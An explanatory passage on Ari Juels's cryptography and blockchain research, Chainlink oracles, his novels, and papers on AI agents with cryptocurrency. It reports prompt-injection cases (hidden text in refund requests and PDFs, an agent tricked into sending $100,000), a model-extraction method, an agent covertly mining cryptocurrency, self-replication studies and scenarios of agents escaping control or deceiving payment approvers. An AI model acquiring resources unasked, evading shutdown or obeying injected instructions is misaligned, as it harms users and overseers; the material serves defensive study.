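Because blockchains make payments public, Juels and his colleagues could also measure a fraud almost completely. In *Forsage*, Kell, Yousaf and colleagues (2021) studied the pyramid scheme of that name, which ran as a smart contract on Ethereum and passed newcomers' payments up to earlier members. They analysed every transaction from its launch in January 2020 to mid-January 2021, covering 1.04 million addresses and payments of 721,000 ETH, or about $226 million. Over 88% of the addresses lost money, 305,785 ETH in total and 0.33 ETH each on average, while the contract's owner made 5,410 ETH. (One person can have several addresses, so the share of people who lost money may differ.) Promoters cited the public code as a reason to trust the scheme, but a professional research engineer needed weeks to work out its rules. In August 2022 the US Securities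 and Exchange Commission charged eleven people over Forsage.

"Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs" (2016), which Juels wrote with Florian Tramèr and three others, shows how customers could copy a secret model that a company charges them to query. The services often returned a probability with each answer. If the model is a logistic regression, a simple kind of model, an attacker can convert each probability into a linear equation in the model's hidden weights. A model with ten inputs has eleven unknowns, so eleven well-chosen queries are enough to copy it. The team copied models on services run by Amazon and BigML, and showed that withholding the probabilities made the theft harder but did not always prevent it. Modern language models are far too large to copy this way, but in 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less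 than $20.

### From Cornell to Chainlink

In 2017, well before he took a job at Chainlink, Juels wrote its first white paper with the company's founders, Steve Ellis and Sergey Nazarov. They proposed that many independent nodes should fetch the same data and a smart contract should combine their answers, so that no single operator could falsify the result. To prevent nodes from copying one another, each would submit a sealed answer and reveal it only after the others had submitted theirs. The three men are also the inventors on a US patent, issued in December 2023, for connecting smart contracts to outside data.

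That design complements the Cornell systems. A network of nodes makes false reports harder to produce, while Town Crier and DECO protect private data and show where an answer came from. Town Crier became part of Chainlink, as Juels explained in *town crier and chainlink*. In the DECO paper, Zhang and colleagues suggested running the system on a network like the one in the 2017 white paper. Chainlink bought DECO from Cornell in 2020, when it hired Juels, and then funded Xiao Wang of Northwestern University to work on implementing DECO. Juels's CV lists patents from 2023 and 2024 on the technology behind Town Crier and DECO, with the papers' authors as inventors.

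In a second white paper, in 2021, Juels, Nazarov, Ellis and a larger group proposed that the oracle networks should also perform computations for smart contracts and put transactions in a fair order. Their defence against bribery requires each node to deposit money, which it loses if it reports falsely. A node that correctly raises the alarm collects the deposits of all the nodes that lied, so a briber has to offer every node more than that total.

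Suppose 20 nodes each deposit $1 million. If half of them lie, the prize is about $10 million, so bribing all 20 would cost about $200 million. Without the prize, a briber would only have to compensate the ten liars for their deposits, which would cost about $10 million. The scheme depends on a slower, more trustworthy backup system to decide who was right.

### Holding both jobs

The arrangement lets Juels's students see their inventions in use and gives Chainlink early access to people who understand them. Lorenz Breidenbach, a co-author of *Flash Boys 2.0*, now leads research and development at Chainlink Labs. Academic research also gives the company ideas it might not have pursued if it were seeking short-term profit.

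The conflict of interest is clearest in Chainlink's two research grants to IC3, because Juels is both Chainlink's chief scientist and a co-director of IC3. Chainlink said when it announced the first grant that the money would support research into improving oracle networks like its own. Its programme pays grants in cash, in its LINK cryptocurrency, or in both. Another co-director, Sirer, also had a business interest in the field, having founded Avalanche, a competitor to Ethereum.

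Juels has disclosed his two roles. He lists both on his home page and declared them to Congress in 2022, and Chainlink named both when it announced the second grant. IC3's competitive grant rounds, open-source rule and variety of funders also limit any one company's influence. But its published conflict policy covers peer review among members, not the positions they hold at companies. Open-source code may also leave commercial questions unsettled when the inventions behind it are patented.

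The conflict matters more for some of his work than for the rest. Any cryptographer can check the proof that DECO hides Bob's balance, whoever paid for it. The *Flash Boys 2.0* team published its code and data in 2019, the year before he became Chainlink's chief scientist, although he had already co-written its white paper. His choice of problems and his advice on how to solve them are harder for outsiders to judge. For instance, Juels has warned about the dangers of transaction ordering while Chainlink has been developing a service to reduce them. Chainlink also gave Giulia Fanti, another member of IC3, a grant for work on that service.

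## What do his novels and papers say about rogue programs and AI?

In 2015, the year Ethereum launched, Juels began warning that smart contracts could be as useful to criminals as to honest traders. He argued this with Ahmed Kosba and Elaine Shi in "The Ring of Gyges" (2016). The title refers to a ring in Plato's *Republic* that makes its wearer invisible, so he can do wrong without fear of punishment.

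In *The Ring of Gyges*, a talk at MIT, Juels (2016) described "criminal smart contracts" for leaking secrets, stealing cryptographic keys, and even murder and arson as feasible in the near future. His later work calls them rogue contracts. They address a trust problem between criminals who are strangers. If one person pays another in advance to commit a crime, the second can keep the money and do nothing, but if payment comes afterwards, the first can refuse to pay. Neither can go to court. Cryptocurrency made it easier to pay without giving a name, but it didn't solve this problem. A smart contract could, by holding the reward from the start and releasing it automatically.

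Juels said in the talk that the results showed an urgent need for legal and technical safeguards, without which smart contracts might not fulfil their promise for honest uses. Publishing also risked giving criminals a manual, so the three researchers left out some details, as Wendy Grossman notes in her net.wars review of Juels's second novel, *The Oracle*. The general idea was already public, and Grossman traces it to Timothy May, a physicist who predicted anonymous markets for assassination and extortion in 1988, twenty years before Bitcoin offered a way to pay.

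### The red balloon

A rogue contract has to determine whether the crime happened and who did it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Juels edited with Giulia Fanti of Carnegie Mellon University, illustrates this with a prank. A contract offers a reward for vandalising the Washington Monument, and someone plans to attach a giant red balloon to it. Beforehand, they send the contract the words "red balloon" in a sealed form that nobody can read or change. After the news reports the balloon, they unseal the message. Only the person responsible was likely to know that detail in advance, so the contract pays them.

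The sealing is standard cryptography, but checking the story against the news is hard. Flight insurance needs only an arrival time, which a simple program can compare with the timetable. News reports are in ordinary prose, and one might call the balloon "an enormous crimson inflatable". In 2016 a smart contract had no dependable way to interpret that. A large language model can read the article and answer yes or no, and an oracle can pass the answer to the contract.

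### Two thrillers

*Tetraktys*, Juels's 2009 novel from Emerald Bay Books, is about a different threat. Members of an ancient Pythagorean cult have discovered how to find the two prime numbers that were multiplied to produce a very large number. RSA encryption relies on this being difficult, so their discovery would break much of the encryption on the internet. A cryptographer who grew up with a parent who was an expert on the classical world helps the US National Security Agency find the cult's members. Grossman remarks that Juels could almost be describing himself.

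*The Oracle* (2024) builds its plot on the 2016 paper. Its narrator develops oracle software in Manhattan. A group calling itself the Delphians publishes a rogue contract offering $10,000 for the death of an archaeology professor. The contract pays out if a search of news sources finds words likely to appear in a report of the death. After the professor is killed, a second contract offers $700,000 for killing seven people on a list. The narrator is first on it, supposedly for insulting the god Apollo, and has a few days to find out who wrote the code. He also helps an FBI art crime investigator look for treasures taken from the temple at Delphi in ancient times.

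The FBI asks the narrator to save himself by making his own oracle report a lie. He objects, "We're building oracles to be the definitive sources of truth", and says that corrupting one would be worse than letting a man die. Blockworks' *How a smart contract gets away with murder* compares this with a real dispute in 2016, after a thief drained an Ethereum investment fund called The DAO. Most of the Ethereum community agreed to change the ledger to recover the money, and a minority refused on principle.

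In an interview for CoinDesk's *What's at the Intersection of Crypto and AI?* (2024), Juels said that contracts like the Delphians' were impossible with existing infrastructure but plausible with existing technology, and at least a few years away. He said they had not been plausible when he began the book because powerful language models did not yet exist. He is more cautious in the novel, where, according to Grossman, he says such contracts are not feasible today and may never be. Grossman also points out that the fictional criminals write flawless code.

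*Outsmarting Smart Contracts* (Kovács, 2024), a review in the Hungarian central bank's journal, describes another of the book's technical ideas, the "multi-block flash loan". An ordinary flash loan needs no collateral because the borrower takes and repays the money in a single transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the whole transaction fails and the lender loses nothing. The novel's version lasts for several blocks, which gives the borrower more time but makes repayment harder to guarantee.

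The reviewers liked the book, with some reservations. Blockworks's reviewer called it cheerful and praised its mixture of art theft, ancient Greece and cryptography, but found it hard to feel suspense when the turning points involved pressing buttons on a computer. The reviewer was also unconvinced that a New Jersey crime family with its own computer prodigy would kidnap the hero to make them millions in cryptocurrency. Kovács thought the explanations were clear, but only for readers with an above-average interest in the subject. She also noticed a joke at the author's expense, in which the narrator doesn't read a certain Cornell professor's papers because he can predict their contents.

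### Money as an escape route

Writing the novel led Juels to think about AI safety more generally. He told CoinDesk that the financial system could be a "vector of AI escape". People worry that an AI agent will get out of its developers' control and take over vehicles, power stations or weapons. He thought they were overlooking money, particularly cryptocurrency, which software can easily handle and use to buy things in the physical world.

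He was nevertheless fairly optimistic about AI doomsday scenarios, though he said he was no expert on them. He compared them to the Y2K bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. The disaster never came, and he expected hidden "circuit breakers" in society's systems to stop a rogue agent too. The comparison is weak because governments and companies spent years repairing their software before 2000 and knew exactly when the problem would occur. His argument fits blockchains especially poorly, because their designers deliberately left out the controls that let a bank stop a payment.

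Juels did suggest some controls developers could add. He said Chainlink's system for moving assets between blockchains already had limits that might contain a malicious agent, and that it might also need a way to detect unusual AI activity. He and his colleagues had begun to think of oracles as gatekeepers, a role that would also suit a company that runs oracles.

The month after that interview appeared, he set out a more detailed plan with Laurence Moroney, then an AI advocate at Google, in *AI Safety for Smart Contracts Is AI Safety for the World* (2024). They imagine a concert promoter, Alice, whose smart contract uses a language model to decide on refunds. She gives a full refund to anyone who cancels at least 30 days ahead. If the company behind the model trains it on differing local ticketing laws and updates it without telling her, the contract might start refusing refunds it used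 to grant. If she also offers refunds for bad weather or airline problems, a customer could hide instructions in a request and trick the model into sending $10,000.

Juels and Moroney proposed three kinds of authentication:

- Models: a contract should be able to identify the exact model it is using and the environment in which it runs, so that neither can change unnoticed.
- Inputs: instead of reading customers' own accounts, Alice's contract could accept only links to trusted weather and airline websites. Oracles can already prove where such data came from.
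- Users: credentials or small payments would make it harder to flood the system with abusive requests.

The second measure would block the crude trick in their example, because the customer would no longer write the text that the model reads. It offers less protection on a website where strangers can post. Allen and colleagues note that a genuine page from a trusted social media platform can still contain a malicious user's instructions.

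### Giving agents cryptocurrency

Juels took a darker view in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm*, a position paper with Bill Marino of the University of Cambridge. Marino and Juels (2025) argue that this access creates dangers that giving an agent ordinary money does not. The current, revised version opens with three incidents. An agent named Lobstar Wilde tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. An agent under development at Alibaba opened hidden network connections and began mining cryptocurrency without being asked. An attacker tricked a third agent, AIxbt, into handing over about $100,000 in Ethereum's currency.

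Marino and Juels blame four properties of blockchains. The first is sovereignty, which means that banks and governments generally cannot freeze an account or block a payment. The second is immutability, which means that nobody can reverse a payment or, in most cases, change a contract. The third is pseudonymity, because accounts are identified by strings of characters instead of people's names. The fourth is "trustless" transactions, in which strangers can do business because a contract guarantees the payment. The 2016 paper centred on this last property.

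Their main example is an agent whose owner tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. It launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, much like Forsage, the real scheme that Juels and his colleagues had studied. They use the example to explain three kinds of harm:

| Harm | Source | In the pyramid scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Nobody can easily stop or undo what the agent does | The contract keeps drawing in victims, perhaps long after the agent has stopped running |
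| Anonymity | An account doesn't show who controls it, or whether a human does | Investigators can't trace the scheme to the agent or count how many other agents are running one |
| Automaticity | A contract guarantees payment, which attracts helpers | The agent spends its profits on bounties for crimes, and those who collect may not know they are working for an AI |

The agent need not be malicious. It could make a mistake, follow a criminal's orders, or pursue a goal its developers never intended. Money is useful for almost any goal, so Marino and Juels expect agents to seek cryptocurrency even when their final aim is harmless. They argue that access to cryptocurrency should count as a "dangerous capability", an ability that evaluators look for when judging whether a model could cause extreme harm. Some tests of whether a model could copy itself and survive independently already include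 setting up a Bitcoin wallet.

The three mishaps support part of this argument by showing that agents with access to cryptocurrency can make expensive mistakes, fall for tricks and seek resources unprompted. No agent in these cases set up a fraudulent contract that nobody could shut down, so the worst harms in the table remain predictions.

Marino and Juels propose several safeguards. Developers should test every agent before release, including those without a wallet, because an agent might learn to use cryptocurrency by itself. The tests should check whether the agent tends to create scams and disguise payments. Wallets could limit spending or require a second signature from a human, and contracts could include a kill switch. Exchanges could watch for patterns typical of AI activity. Companies that issue stablecoins, tokens worth a fixed amount of ordinary currency, can often freeze them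 and could require proof that a human approved any unusual payment.

Spending limits and second signatures should work well for an agent whose owner wants to control it, but they would be less effective against a criminal's agent, because the criminal could leave them out, along with the kill switch. Marino and Juels also warn that an agent might deceive the person meant to approve its payments.

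Marino and Juels record three objections to their argument. One is that blockchains are easier to control than they suggest. Police can identify people when they exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, issuers can freeze stablecoins, and Ethereum has reversed a theft at least once. Marino and Juels agree that these controls would make the harms milder, and say that many of their safeguards rely on them. Another objection is that people exaggerate the risks of AI, and that developers may learn to make agents safe. Marino and Juels call the opposing views reasonable in many cases and do not rebut this one.

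The third objection is that these are familiar blockchain crimes with a new culprit. Marino and Juels reply that agents can operate on a far larger scale than people, make mistakes of their own, and develop unplanned abilities and intermediate goals. These are good reasons to expect more harm, including harm without a human culprit, but it is less clear that the harms are new in kind. Forsage was created by people, and its victims also faced a contract that nobody could switch off.

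### Securing the whole system

IC3 released the survey in June 2026 and revised it in August. Juels and his 24 co-authors examine what AI and blockchain technology can do for each other. Juels told the University of Bern that combining the two naively "can be like soldering Jell-O", because cryptography gives definite guarantees while nobody fully understands AI models.

Allen and colleagues argue that AI security depends on the whole system. Developers usually try to make the model refuse bad requests, but when an agent has access to money and computers, its security also depends on its data, its memory and the machine it runs on. In their example, a bank uses a model to assess loans, and an applicant submits a PDF bank statement with hidden text that makes the model misread the balance. The loan officer who checks the document sees nothing wrong.

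"Props for Machine-Learning Security" recommends a "protected pipeline", or Prop, which combines two technologies from Juels's earlier work. For a loan application, an oracle fetches the applicant's statement directly from the bank, and the model runs inside a trusted execution environment. The lender receives only the decision and a certificate showing which model ran and where the data came from. Hospitals could use the same design to train a diagnostic model on patients' records without seeing one another's data.

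The pipeline limits the ways an attacker can reach the model, but it can't correct the model's own mistakes. Trusted hardware has known security flaws and can slow training considerably. Allen and colleagues also say researchers still need a way to measure how much harder these pipelines make an attack.

Juels and his colleagues have studied "CoinAlgs", which are programs, often run by AI, that invest money for a group of people. If the program's strategy is public, competitors can copy it or trade ahead of it, as the bots in *Flash Boys 2.0* did. If the strategy is secret, insiders who know it can trade ahead of their own investors. The team proved that this trade-off is unavoidable in their mathematical models and tested it in simulations with real blockchain data. They suggest slightly randomising the trades inside trusted hardware to make them harder for insiders to predict, but they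 have not yet established how well this works.

### Agents that nobody can switch off

Allen and colleagues also consider "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody can shut down. Someone might release one deliberately, or an ordinary agent might escape and copy itself onto other computers. In one study they cite, models made working copies of themselves on the same machine. In another, from 2025, models completed many of the steps needed to spread to outside computers but not all of them, and had particular trouble with identity checks. Models have improved greatly since then.

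A bad reputation can't stop such an agent, because people learn of the harm only after it has happened and the operator may be anonymous. Allen and colleagues suggest capping an agent's spending and adding circuit breakers that suspend it when it starts spending unusually fast. In 2024 Juels trusted that circuit breakers already existed. But according to the survey, engineers still have to build them, and how to stop an agent on a network that nobody controls is an open research question.

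In the survey, Allen and colleagues are more sceptical of companies that say a cryptocurrency wallet makes an agent autonomous. They say an agent has "intelligence autonomy" if it can decide what to do from its own observations, and "execution autonomy" if nobody can tamper with it or shut it down. A wallet provides neither. It lets the agent make payments without asking a human each time, which ordinary payment systems can also allow, and the owner can still turn off the server.

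This is compatible with Marino and Juels's warning. For their worst cases to happen, an agent with a wallet must also evade the controls on exchanges or run on a decentralised network that no single owner can switch off. Money could help the agent do this by letting it pay for computers.

### Oracles that refuse to answer

Language models also make mistakes, which matters when their answers trigger payments. In a Chainlink Labs study that the survey cites, OpenAI's GPT-4o settled 1,660 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. It was right 89.3% of the time. Human answers in a system run by UMA were right 98.2% of the time, so the model's error rate was about six times as high. The comparison is rough because UMA uses a different process, which gives others 48 hours to challenge a result.

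GPT-4o got 99.7% of the sports questions right. Language models did worse on questions about the order of events, or about how often a politician would say a certain phrase at a rally. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models are much stronger, so its score is a poor guide to what an oracle could achieve now. The error rate affects whether criminals would trust a rogue contract, because someone it wrongly refused to pay would have nobody to complain to, whereas bettors can dispute a wrong result.

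Allen and colleagues propose that oracles refuse requests that seem likely to serve a crime. Juels had discussed stopping malicious uses at the oracle in a 2024 podcast, Epicenter's *Chainlink*. A request may look innocent, such as one to check whether a news article mentions a red balloon, so the oracle would need to see the code of the contract that sent it. That code might reveal a reward for vandalism. The oracle would still block some legitimate contracts and miss some criminal ones.

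This is a milder version of what the FBI wants in the novel, since the oracle would withhold an answer instead of giving a false one. But the operator would still have to judge what people may use the system for, which the narrator wanted to avoid.

The proposal also works only if criminals have to use an oracle with such checks. Someone could set up a rogue oracle that answers every question. If it were reliable and hard to shut down, the other oracles' refusals would achieve little. But its customers would have to trust whoever set it up, and that person might take bribes or work for the police.
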